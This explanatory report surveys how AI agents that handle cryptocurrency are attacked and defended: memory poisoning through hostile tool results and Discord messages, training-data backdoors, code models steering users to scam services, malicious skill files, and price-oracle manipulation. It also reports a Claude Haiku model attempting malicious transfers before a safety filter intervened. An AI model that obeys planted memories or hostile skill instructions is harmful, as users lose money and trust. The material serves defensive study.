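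Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low total mainly because it refused to save the text. But when the researchers tried previously successful attacks on the public websites, 24 of 25 planted the memory in Claude, the same number as in ChatGPT. A low average therefore gives little protection against an attacker who reuses texts that work.

Warnings in the system prompt also had uneven results. An automatically optimised warning reduced the share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 saved from 81 to 2.5 percent, but attacks adapted to the warning raised it to 37.5 percent. Claude and Gemini saved none in either case.

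How easily an attacker can exploit an agent's memory depends on the memory program as well as the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory programs through sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They added hostile text to a single tool result, then let the agent continue normally. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15 to 46 percent of the sequences, depending on the memory program. When another model rewrote the text to suit each program, the range rose to 30 to 71 percent.

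The attack was weaker when the agent's memory held many harmless entries, because the false entry had to compete with them for retrieval. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent obeyed the hostile text in at most about 5 percent of later tasks. It never obeyed when using a program called Letta, but with another program, Memora, it still obeyed at least once in 45 percent of sequences. Yang and colleagues also found that false entries multiply. When an agent acts on one, it saves a record of what it did, and that record may repeat the instruction, so deleting the original entry may leave copies behind.

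The high success rates of these attacks often depend on favourable conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises an earlier attack for this reason. Its inventors had reported that agents saved over 95 percent of the false entries. The newer tests are more realistic because the attacker controls only a document or a tool result. They still favour an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system, but this is easy when the agent's framework is public, as ElizaOS is.

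### Separate memories for separate users

The Discord attack worked because one person's words entered the history that the agent used for someone else. The memory software can prevent this by storing each entry under the account it came from and searching only the requester's entries. The software has to apply this filter itself, because telling the model to ignore other people's entries would be only another cautious prompt. Separating entries does not help a user who gives the agent a hostile document, as in the tests of Pulipaka and colleagues, because the false entry is then stored in that user's own memory.

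Separating memory by user removes much of what makes the agent useful to a group. According to Patlan and colleagues, DAOs want shared memory so that the agent can remind members of earlier decisions, point out where they agree, and use what one member said to answer another. A DAO could keep a shared record for discussion and a separate memory for transactions, but the agent could then no longer act directly on decisions it remembers from the discussion. The software would also have to know which X and Discord accounts belong to the same member, and a mistaken link would again let one person's messages affect another's memory.

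### A recorded author and a record of ancestry

A shared memory is safer if each entry records its author, channel and time in fields that the model cannot edit. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also signs every entry with its author's private key, so nobody can forge an entry in another author's name. But if the agent reads a hostile web page and saves its own summary, any false claims in it will carry the agent's genuine signature.

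MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries led to each new one. It estimates the influence of each earlier entry as a number between 0 and 1 and treats the link as strong if the number reaches a chosen threshold. If a chain of strong links connects the new entry to an outside source, MemLineage marks the entry as untrusted. The agent may still read an untrusted entry, but the software blocks any payment that relies on it.

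The threshold is hard to set, because each rewriting can make the outside influence look weaker. In one of their tests, Ouyang and Hou assume that the estimate starts at 0.9 and keeps 70 percent of its value at each further step. After K steps it is

0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹

which gives 0.9 for the first summary and about 0.22 for the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first summary and miss the fifth, while a very low threshold would mark many harmless entries as untrusted. In a small test with six banking cases and a setup made deliberately vulnerable, every attack succeeded against signatures alone and none against MemLineage.

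Xu and colleagues avoid estimating influence. Under their rule, a claim in memory never has more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among its sources

One defence ranks information by how much its source is trusted. From lowest to highest, the ranks are unknown sources, outside text, trusted tools, the user's history, details the user has confirmed, and the system itself. A purchase must rest on information ranked at least as high as a confirmed detail. The platform records a confirmation only when the user presses a button, so a memory entry claiming that the user agreed does not qualify. In synthetic tests, false memories written by Qwen-2.5-14B led to an unauthorised action in 93 percent of cases without a defence and in none with this one. That result follows almost directly from the rule, as long as the platform's labels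 are correct. Keeping them correct is harder in a working agent that draws on many tools.

Either system would let a DAO's agent keep reading the shared memory but would limit how it could act on what it reads. Under the lowest-authority rule, a claim summarized from a discussion among fifty members is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who supported it, so the agent could report what the group seems to want but could not spend money on that basis. Recording who wrote each entry also helps little in a group that anyone can join under one or more invented names.

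### Write permissions and expiry

Restricting what enters memory is simpler than tracking it afterwards. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested such restrictions on an email assistant against an attack that steals personal data. One hostile email planted a false memory, and the user mentioned a sensitive subject 100 harmless sessions later. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a memory that stores short passages of conversation, the attack succeeded in 85 percent of runs, and the assistant completed 99 percent of its ordinary tasks without an attack.

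Saving only the user's messages reduced the attack success rate to 5 percent and task completion to 89 percent. The assistant could no longer recall its own suggestions. Saving nothing from sessions in which the assistant read outside text also reduced the attack success rate to 5 percent, but task completion fell to 71 percent. A stricter rule, a form of information flow control, let the assistant save outside text but stopped it from sending anything after reading such text or retrieving a memory derived from it. No attack succeeded under this rule, and the assistant completed 71 percent of its tasks, but it could not read an email and then answer it.

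Das and colleagues assume that the user is honest, but a group cannot assume that all its members are. The attacker on Discord was a user, so a rule that saves only users' messages would have saved the false log entries. A group has to decide which members may write to lasting memory. It could let everyone propose entries and have a few moderators approve them. This takes the moderators' time and delays the agent's learning. It also gives attackers a reason to steal the moderators' accounts, and it gives a few people more influence in an organisation that may have been set up to distribute influence widely.

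An expiry date limits how long an undetected false entry can do harm, because the software stops retrieving the entry after that date unless somebody has checked and renewed it. Without such a rule, false memories do not reliably fade. In tests by Das and colleagues, the attack worked about as well after 100 sessions as at the start. Yang and colleagues saw it weaken over time with four of their memory programs, but not with Letta when no long history preceded the attack. Because false entries multiply, a copy or summary should keep the expiry date of its source. Otherwise, each rewriting would extend the false entry's life. Expiry does nothing against an attack that succeeds on the first day, and an attacker can post the text again. The agent would also lose access to old decisions that a DAO wants it to remember, unless members keep renewing them.

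### A fresh check of payment details

The remaining safeguard is for false entries that get past the others. Before the agent signs a payment, ordinary software checks that each detail comes from the current request or a record the user has confirmed. In the ElizaOS experiment, comparing the recipient in the tool call with the address in the request on X would have exposed the substitution, regardless of what was in the agent's memory.

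The check is harder when the request omits details. "Pay the designer as usual" contains neither an address nor an amount. The agent can look in its memory for a suggestion, but the software then has to match it against a confirmed contact or ask the user through another channel, such as a phone notification. Other settings, such as leverage, also need checking. Patlan and colleagues illustrate their attack with a false memory that makes an agent copy a trade at 50 times leverage, where borrowed money multiplies any gain or loss by 50. The user doesn't mention leverage, so the software can't check it against the request. A fixed default would be safer than a remembered value. Votes also need a check, because a false memory can change how an agent votes without moving any money.

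Patlan and colleagues also suggest using approved addresses and separate confirmations, but consider them cumbersome for users who often pay new recipients. They regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation, and would rather train models to understand financial duties. Their evidence for training is the experiment in which two of 121 attacks succeeded. Comparing addresses does not depend on how well a model has learned to resist attacks, and it interrupts the user only when a detail is missing or does not match.

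In a group, a matching request is not enough, because the member who wrote it may have no right to spend the group's money. The group has to decide who can confirm a payment, how many of them must agree, and what the agent does if none of them answers before a price moves or a vote closes.

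## Verifying the data that teaches an agent, and testing what it has learned

The request "Swap 1 ETH for dollars" contains no address to check a payment against, so the agent has to supply the addresses of the exchange and the USDC contract from what it has learned. If it learned them from a false tutorial, it can follow the request faithfully and still send the ETH to a thief.

An agent learns from four kinds of teaching data. Training text is the collection of web pages, books and code from which a developer builds a language model. Fine-tuning examples are sample requests with good answers that the developer later uses to adjust the model's behaviour. Both change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Removing one false statement from the weights is much harder than deleting a file.

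Reference documents and skill files enter the context as stored knowledge, k, and leave the weights unchanged. An agent usually searches a collection of documents for passages related to the request. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of blockchain agents, describes this technique as a source of up-to-date knowledge. A skill file gives instructions for a type of task and often includes code for the agent to run.

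| Teaching data | Who can write it | How a falsehood enters | When it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Anyone who publishes on the web | The developer's software collects a scam site or a planted page | Months or years later, when a user asks about that subject |
| Fine-tuning examples | The developer's staff and outside contractors | A contractor copies a wrong answer or plants one | After the developer releases the adjusted model |
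| Reference documents | Their authors, and anyone who can edit or imitate them | A page goes out of date, or an impostor publishes a copy | At the first request that retrieves the passage |
| Skill files | Often anyone with an account on a public registry | A publisher adds a harmful instruction or program to a useful skill | At installation or first use |

### How few documents can poison a model

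In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the size of the web keeps a few false pages from affecting a model. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor.

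The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard training run used about 20 tokens per weight, so the poisoned share of the text was

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × number of weights)

That is 0.0035 percent for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

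Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

None of this shows that 250 web pages could make a commercial agent pay a thief. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether training a model to take a harmful action in a particular situation would require more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A real attacker would also have to get the pages past the developer's filters. But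 passing ordinary tests does not rule out a backdoor, because it stays inactive in any test that lacks its trigger.

### Code models that recommend scam services

An ordinary question from a user can trigger a planted falsehood, so an attacker doesn't need a secret trigger. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a script to buy tokens on Pump.fun, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. The platform offered no official way for outside programs to trade, and scammers had created a fake service for doing so. ChatGPT's script sent the wallet's private key to that service, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the script. The scammers had posted documentation for the service on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, so a quick search would have seemed to confirm that it was genuine.

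To find out whether this was a rare accident, Chen and colleagues collected 28,570 pages from databases of known scam sites. Three language models read the pages and wrote plausible programming requests on the same subjects. The same three models and a fourth, DeepSeek V3, then answered more than 265,000 of these requests with code, and three scam detection services checked the web addresses in the code. On average, 4.24 percent of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate would presumably be lower for ordinary requests, because every request in the study was based on a scam page.

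The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four models and gave them to seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious code for 12.9 percent, GPT-5 for 22.0 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 for 34.3 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 for 47.3 percent. These figures come from a deliberately hard set, in which about a quarter of the requests themselves mentioned a scam address. Gemini's lead is also due in large part to its filters, which blocked 40 percent of the requests. Among the requests that each model completed, Gemini's rate was 22 percent and GPT-5's was 25 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

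General safety filters barely helped. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious programs that the seven models wrote, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 percent. These filters look for harmful language, and a program that calls a scam service contains none. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check each address lowered its rate of malicious programs from 50 to 29 percent.

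Chen and colleagues recommend that ordinary software extract every web address from the code and look it up in databases of known scams. This check would have caught every case in the study, because the researchers used such databases to decide which programs were malicious. The check would miss a scam that nobody has reported, and databases differ in what they contain. The maintainers of a blocklist run by the wallet company MetaMask added 62 missing domains that the study had found. The Pump.fun theft also depended on the user putting a private key into the script. An agent that cannot read its own key, as in ElizaOS, cannot send it to anyone.

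### Skill files that steal wallets

OpenClaw, the program that ran Lobstar Wilde, can load skill files from a public registry called ClawHub. On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had audited were malicious, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that a later scan found more than 824 malicious skills among about 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,184, which the security group Antiy CERT traced to twelve accounts. Publishing a skill required only a file and an account more than a week old, and no marketplace tied a skill to a verified identity.

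Most of these skills looked like useful tools, but their instructions asked the user or the agent to install another program first, and that program was malware. On Apple computers it was usually Atomic Stealer. According to *SoK* (2026), Atomic Stealer took keys from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, along with browser passwords and access keys for language models. A thief who has a wallet's private key can sign transactions without the agent, so checks on the agent's tool calls would not stop the theft.

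*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories. Of these, 247 targeted wallets, recovery phrases or particular blockchains, and one account had published 78 percent of those 247. Of all 703, 86 percent used the false requirement, and two accounts had published 81 percent. Counts of malicious skills therefore mostly measure how often a few people uploaded copies, and they do not measure how many users lost money.

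Sources disagree about how often these files manipulate the model as well as the computer. *SoK* reports that 91 percent of malicious skills contained prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues found it nearly absent, with only twelve skills targeting the agent's goals, identity or order of instructions. The gap probably comes from different definitions of prompt injection. Whether an instruction to install a false requirement counts as prompt injection or ordinary fraud depends on whether it is meant for the agent or the user.

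Outside ClawHub, malicious skills seem to have been rarer. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran those in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords to see whether the skills would steal them. In these tests, 762 skills behaved suspiciously, and a manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. One actor had made 54 percent of those. The true number of malicious skills may be higher, because the researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills. Each test also lasted at most 60 seconds, so it would have missed a skill that waits a day, or until the wallet holds a certain sum.

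### What skill scanners miss

Registries now scan skills, with mixed results. Guo and colleagues tested twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they treated as harmless. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and confirmed them in test runs.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
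|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

Scanners that use a language model catch more because they can compare what a skill promises with what it does, but many honest skills also install programs or ask for passwords. If 1 percent of the skills in a registry are malicious, the share of Sentry's warnings that are correct is

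(0.01 × 0.984) / (0.01 × 0.984 + 0.99 × 0.234) ≈ 0.04

so 24 of every 25 warnings would be false. A registry of less popular skills might produce fewer false alarms, since Guo and colleagues chose the most downloaded skills as a demanding test. VirusTotal's near-perfect record on harmless skills also looks better than it is. ClawHub already uses VirusTotal to screen its skills, according to *MalSkills* (2026), so most files that would have set it off were probably gone before the test.

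*MalSkills* applied its scanner to 150,000 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 of them. Of those 400, 262 were previously unreported and were listed in three registries that already had security checks. A listing in a screened registry is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe, so an owner who gives an agent a wallet needs to have its skills checked separately.

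### Checking a tutorial that names a contract address

Suppose a developer wants an agent to trade on an exchange and finds a tutorial that gives the address of the exchange's contract on the blockchain Base. Before letting the agent use the tutorial, the developer has to establish who wrote it. Finding it on four well-known sites doesn't prove that the exchange did, as the Pump.fun case showed, because one person can post it on all of them. The developer should check whether the exchange's own website, found independently of the tutorial, links to it.

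If the exchange signs its documentation, the developer can check the signature with the exchange's public key. The key has to come from somewhere other than the tutorial, because an impostor can supply a matching key and signature. Many tutorials are unsigned, and for those the developer can record only where and when they got the file.

Next the developer records the file's hash, a short number that a standard procedure computes from its entire contents. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same one. The agent's software recomputes the hash each time it loads the tutorial and refuses the file if the hash has changed. This stops an attacker from replacing the address after the review, but the hash will still match if the address was false from the start. The hash also doesn't cover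 other pages the agent has to fetch to follow the tutorial, so each of those needs its own.

A reviewer other than the author then reads the text and any code, and checks whether the task requires any request to install something, any transfer of a private key off the computer, or any unlimited allowance. A scanner can help show the reviewer where to look, but its approval should not replace the reading.

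The developer can check the tutorial's factual claims against the blockchain. The first check is to query a computer on the Base network to see whether a contract exists at the address, since a tutorial may give the address for a different blockchain. If the exchange has published its contract's source code, the developer can check that it produces the code stored at the address. The contract's settings show which token address it uses for USDC, and this should match the one Circle publishes. An exact copy of the exchange's contract controlled by a thief would also pass these checks. To distinguish the two, the developer needs the exchange's own list of addresses, or evidence that the account that created this contract also created the exchange's others.

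A tutorial that passes goes into quarantine. The agent may read it and propose swaps, but only on a test network or in simulation. The developer checks whether the proposals go to the expected contract and whether the tutorial has changed the agent's behaviour in unrelated tasks. The tutorial then enters the agent's reference collection with a provenance record, which lists the author, source, hash, reviewer, date of the blockchain check and an expiry date. The record needs an expiry date because the exchange may move to a new contract while the tutorial and its hash stay the same.

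If the tutorial later proves false, the developer has to withdraw it everywhere. The provenance record should show which agents loaded it, so the developer can also find the notes those agents saved from it and the allowances they granted to the false address. Blocking the tutorial's hash stops only exact copies, because changing one word changes the hash. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, notes that their makers republish them under new names and accounts. Searching the collection for the false address would catch more copies.

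For fine-tuning examples, the developer can follow most of the same steps, but withdrawing an example means retraining the model or trying to weaken the false association through further training. An agent's owner usually has no access to the training text. The only practical protection against a falsehood in that text is to take addresses from a verified source at the time of payment, and never from what the model learned in training.

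Checking a single document this way takes hours of skilled work. That is reasonable when thousands of dollars will pass through an address, but not when an agent is supposed to read unfamiliar documentation and trade within the same minute. Several developers could share the cost of a review if they all trust the reviewer.

### Props: proof of where training data came from

A signature helps only if the source provides one, and most websites don't sign their contents in a form that a reader can pass on. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes "protected pipelines", or props, to fill this gap. The paper mainly addresses a shortage of training data, which it aims to relieve by opening up the deep web, the data that search engines cannot reach because it is behind logins. By one estimate, the deep web is about a hundred times as large as the public web. Using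 its data for training requires keeping the data private and proving that nobody has altered it.

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a trading agent on real customer records from an exchange. If a customer sent a file, the developer couldn't tell whether the customer had edited it. In a prop, an oracle retrieves the records through the customer's account and supplies proof that they came from the exchange. A protected computing environment can then use them for training without showing them to the developer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) stresses that the exchange doesn't have to change its systems. It also describes a "transparent" version for data that needs authentication but not secrecy. This version suits public material such as the exchange tutorial, because the developer could prove to others which website supplied the text that an agent learned from.

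The survey calls these security properties theoretical. Even a prop that worked perfectly would establish only where the data came from. It could confirm that a scam tutorial came from Medium, but somebody would still have to decide which sources to approve, and an approved source can be wrong. Props would help most when the source has direct knowledge of the fact, as an exchange does of its trades and Circle does of its contract address, and least with the general web text that makes up most training data.

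### Teaching agents what has changed

Much of what a model gets wrong about blockchains is out of date, because its training text ends at some date and its answers reflect that date unless its context includes newer information. ETHSKILLS is a set of skill files meant to correct this. Griffith, who built it with the developer group BuidlGuidl and the Ethereum Foundation, lists facts that models tend not to know, such as the existence of ERC-8004 and x402. agskills.dev's *ethskills*, a copy of the project's introduction, claims that models invent contract addresses. It also says they assume a fee of 30 billionths of an ETH per unit of computation, when the actual figure is 0.05 billionths. An agent using the old figure would overestimate its fees 600-fold.

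Some of these corrections are easy to verify. According to skills.sh's *Ethereum Standards*, ERC-8004 went live on 29 January 2026, and anyone can check that date against the block in which the contract first appeared. But the fee changes constantly, so a file that corrects an outdated number will eventually be outdated itself. An agent should read the current fee from the network.

ETHSKILLS also shows why good and bad skill files are hard to tell apart. Its top file, reproduced in skills.sh's *ethskills*, opens with "You are probably wrong about Ethereum" and directs the model to other files for the corrections. A malicious file could open with the same sentence, because any correction has to override what the model has already learned. The ETHSKILLS file also contains a harmless instruction to write "onchain" without a hyphen, which shows that the file can influence an agent's behaviour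 as well as its facts. ClawHub's page for ETHSKILLS has carried the warning "Skill flagged — suspicious patterns detected", which may well be a false alarm, since scanners often raise them about skills that download things.

*ETHSkills*, the project's entry on Ethereum's website, advertises that agents can fetch the files from a web address with nothing to install. An agent that does this always gets the latest corrections, but it also gets any change that a mistaken editor or an intruder has just made. Saving a reviewed copy and its hash keeps unreviewed changes from reaching the agent, but the copy goes out of date. A developer could keep using the reviewed copy and review new versions on a schedule, with faster review for security fixes.

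Authorship is simpler when a product's maker also writes the skill file. OpenZeppelin, which publishes a widely used library of smart contract code, released skills for it because coding agents rely on outdated versions. Its example is a token contract that uses version 4 features removed in version 5. The company says such code can compile and look correct but behave wrongly. OpenZeppelin is promoting its own product, but it is also the best authority on what the current version contains.

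Developers can also train a model on examples of deception, as Patlan and colleagues did with false memories. Chen and colleagues suggest using their scam-eliciting requests in the same way, or to make a model unlearn the connection between an ordinary task and a malicious address. Individual addresses are a poor target for this training because scammers can replace them in minutes. The service that stole the Pump.fun user's key had moved to a new domain by August 2025. Teaching the model that no trading service needs a private key would stay useful for longer. Examples of deception need the same provenance checks as other training data, because a contractor who mislabels a scam as safe would teach the model to trust it.

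### Testing judgement against misleading information

An agent that has read a correction will not necessarily use it. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAIA, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find reliable information about cryptocurrency when much of what is online is wrong or manipulative. Its 178 questions came from more than 10,000 user queries. Experts reviewed the best candidates and confirmed that each final question had a reproducible answer. The agents had 23 tools, including web search and services that read blockchain data directly.

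Sixteen people from university blockchain clubs and blockchain startups answered a tenth of the questions with the same kinds of tools and averaged 80 percent. The researchers ran each of 17 models five times per question. The table shows five of these models, including some of the newest, from August and September 2025.

| Model | Without tools, majority of five runs | With tools, majority of five runs | With tools, one attempt | With tools, right at least once in five |
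|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.6% | 62.9% | 56.2% | 72.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19.1% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 13.5% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.5% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 61.2% |

Benchmarks often report the last column, but Dai and colleagues argue that it is misleading for an agent that handles money, because the agent cannot reverse four bad trades after making a good one. They also found that 55.5 percent of tool calls were searches of Google or Twitter, while 35.6 percent went to the blockchain services. For one question, the models had to find how many tokens people had launched on Pump.fun in a given month. A single request to a blockchain data service would have returned the answer, but all 17 models failed. Typically they searched the web, found outdated articles and speculation, and based a wrong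 answer on them.

The gap between GPT-5 and the human participants is less certain than it looks, because the humans were tested on only about 18 questions, a tenth of the benchmark, while the models answered all 178. A slightly easier or harder selection could have moved the human average by ten points. By late 2026 these models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The models' preference for web search is the more useful finding, because a developer can test for it in any new model and can require the agent's software to fetch certain facts only from the blockchain.

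CAIA tests how well agents do research, but an agent that answers its questions well may still pay a swindler. *TraderBench* (2026) is closer to a test of trading because it places agents in cryptocurrency markets with increasing levels of manipulation. *ScamWorld* (2026) gives agents honest requests to carry out on fraudulent websites, where completing the site's normal steps may mean accepting harmful terms.

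*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tests recent models with a wallet on a local test blockchain. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained misleading material, such as a false invoice, a fake trading pool and documentation for a fake bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains). Both models ignored the invoice and the fake pool. Opus also declined a malicious token giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a contract, while Haiku reported that it had tried to follow both before a safety filter stopped it. It is encouraging that the models themselves rejected most of the attacks, but the test had only 20 runs, and the agents knew they were working on a research blockchain, which may have made them more careful.

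A test for a particular agent should resemble the work it will do. Developers could give it ordinary payments, outdated documents, false addresses and requests it should refuse or refer to its owner. They should count refusals separately from wrong payments, because a refusal causes a delay rather than a loss of money. They also need enough legitimate tasks to detect an agent that passes by refusing everything.

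### From a test network to a larger budget

An agent that passes can receive money in stages, starting on a test network such as Sepolia. Running the agent there reveals wrong units, wrong addresses and crashes. A test network is less useful for judging trades, because its prices have little connection to the real market and few thieves target coins with no value. A local copy of the real blockchain has real contracts and prices, but nobody else is trading on it.

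In the second stage the agent receives a small budget that its owner can afford to lose completely, and the wallet itself, rather than the model, has to enforce the limit. The owner compares every transaction with what the user asked for and raises the budget only after a set number of correct ones. Statistics give a rough idea of how many that should be. If an agent completes n independent and representative tasks without an error, its true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most about

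3 / n

After 300 transactions without an error, the agent may still be wrong once in 100. If it makes 100 transactions a month of up to $20 each, accidental errors at that rate would cost at most $20 a month on average. They could cost $2,000 a month if the limit were $2,000 per transaction. This calculation excludes attackers, who can repeat a successful trick until the whole budget is gone, so the total budget also needs a limit.

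The argument for staged access rests on this kind of reasoning more than on trials. A small budget also leaves the agent's resistance to attacks almost untested, because thieves have little reason to use a good attack on a wallet with $50 in it, and a malicious skill file can be written to stay inactive until the balance grows. Months of small payments without problems are therefore good evidence about the agent's own errors but weaker evidence about attacks. Before each budget increase, the owner should have someone who knows the agent's defences try to attack it.

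Testing in real markets is slow as well. *TraderBench* reports that another benchmark, LiveTradeBench, needs 50 days of live trading for each round, and a provider may change the model during that time. A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, skill files and tools that produced it. If the owner has recorded the version or hash of each, they can detect any change and return the agent to a smaller budget until the new combination has passed.

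## False information from price feeds, tools and model connections

An agent that passes its tests and ignores every hidden instruction can still lose money, because it relies on data from other people's computers. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) altered one part of a trading agent at a time, such as its market data or its record of what it owned. Small changes were enough to make agents put their money into very few assets and suffer large losses.

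*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents. None both records where a piece of news came from and checks it against other sources. Builders copy a few such designs and connect them to the same news feeds, so one false report can reach many agents at once. In a simulated market with 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Real markets also contain people and other kinds of software, which might dampen such a crash.

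### How one trade can distort a price

An agent can read the price of ETH from an exchange's pool on the blockchain. Many pools follow the rule

x · y = k

where x is the amount of ETH, y is the amount of USDC and k stays constant if we ignore fees. A trader may add one currency and take out the other as long as the product remains the same. For a very small trade, the price of one ETH is y / x.

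Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2.5 million USDC, so ETH costs 2,500 USDC. A trader adds another 2.5 million USDC, bringing the pool's total to 5 million. The pool must keep the product of its ETH and USDC amounts constant, so it keeps 500 ETH and gives the trader the other 500. The pool's price is now 5,000,000 / 500 = 10,000 USDC, although nothing has changed in the wider market. An agent that relies on this price might pay four times the market price for ETH elsewhere. A lending contract that uses it would lend four times as much as it should to someone who offers ETH as security.

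If the trader sells the 500 ETH back in the same transaction, the pool returns the whole 2.5 million USDC, and the manipulation costs only fees. The trader doesn't need to own the money and can borrow it through a flash loan. Flash loans require no collateral because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays the loan within it.

One defence is to average the price over time. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so 30 minutes contain 150 blocks. If the average uses one price per block, taken after the last trade, a distortion that the trader reverses within the block has no effect. If the trader leaves the false price in place for one block, the arithmetic average is

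(149 × 2,500 + 10,000) / 150 = 2,550

or 2 percent too high. The trader also takes a real risk, because others can now sell ETH to the pool at the inflated price until it falls back to 2,500. The trader would then be left with 500 ETH that cost 2.5 million USDC and are worth 1.25 million.

To raise the average to 5,000, an attacker would have to hold the price at 10,000 for 50 blocks while other traders pushed it down, or push it to 377,500 for a single block, which would take about 28 million USDC. In a pool ten times as large, either attack would take ten times as much money. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites formal work from 2020 that also links an average's resistance to manipulation to the depth of the pool. However, Algithami warns that attacks over several blocks can distort even long averages, and a validator who controls consecutive blocks can leave out the trades that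 would correct the price.

Averaging also makes the price lag behind the market. If the market price falls from 2,500 to 2,000 and stays there, the 30-minute average is still 2,250 after 15 minutes, and an agent that buys at that price overpays by 12.5%.

### Several sources, fresh data and refusal

An agent's software can also query several oracles, services that supply outside facts to smart contracts or agents, and use the median (middle) answer. If five oracles report 2,498, 2,500, 2,501, 2,503 and 10,000, their mean is about 4,000, but their median is 2,501. An attacker would have to corrupt three of the five to control the result. The method works only if the oracles are independent, since three that read the same manipulated pool will all report the same false price. Waiting for enough answers usually adds seconds of delay.

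A correct price goes out of date, so the software should reject any reading older than, say, 60 seconds. This adds no delay when the reading is fresh. But some oracles publish a new price only when the market has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed, and that time can be an hour. A strict age limit would then keep the agent idle in a quiet market even though the last price is still right. Timing errors can be expensive even without an attacker. In March 2026, mismatched timestamps in an oracle run by Chaos Labs led to $27 million of mistaken liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral) on the lending service Aave, according to Protos' *Supra patched oracle on 11 other chains before $9M Hedera exploit*.

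The software can refuse to trade when price sources differ by more than a chosen margin, such as 2 percent. The delay has no upper limit, because nobody knows when the sources will agree again. Prices tend to diverge most in a crash, when an owner may be most eager to sell. An attacker who can distort one source can also use this rule to keep the agent out of the market. Waiting costs little if the agent buys a token once a month, but it can cost a lot if the agent has to add collateral to a loan before the lender sells the existing collateral.

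Layers of such checks reduce the error but may not remove it. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, 2026) combines protections at the data source, in the smart contract and in the operating system. In Xiong's own experiments, they cut the price deviation caused by an attack from 55.56 percent to under 5 percent, though a 5 percent error still costs $500 on a $10,000 trade.

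### The theft from Ostium

In July 2026 an attacker stole $23.75 million from Ostium, an exchange on the Arbitrum blockchain where people bet on the prices of stocks, commodities and currencies. According to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026), the attacker compromised the computers outside the blockchain that supplied Ostium's prices and disguised false price reports as valid ones. The attacker then opened and closed large bets at an artificial profit, which came from a vault that other users had funded.

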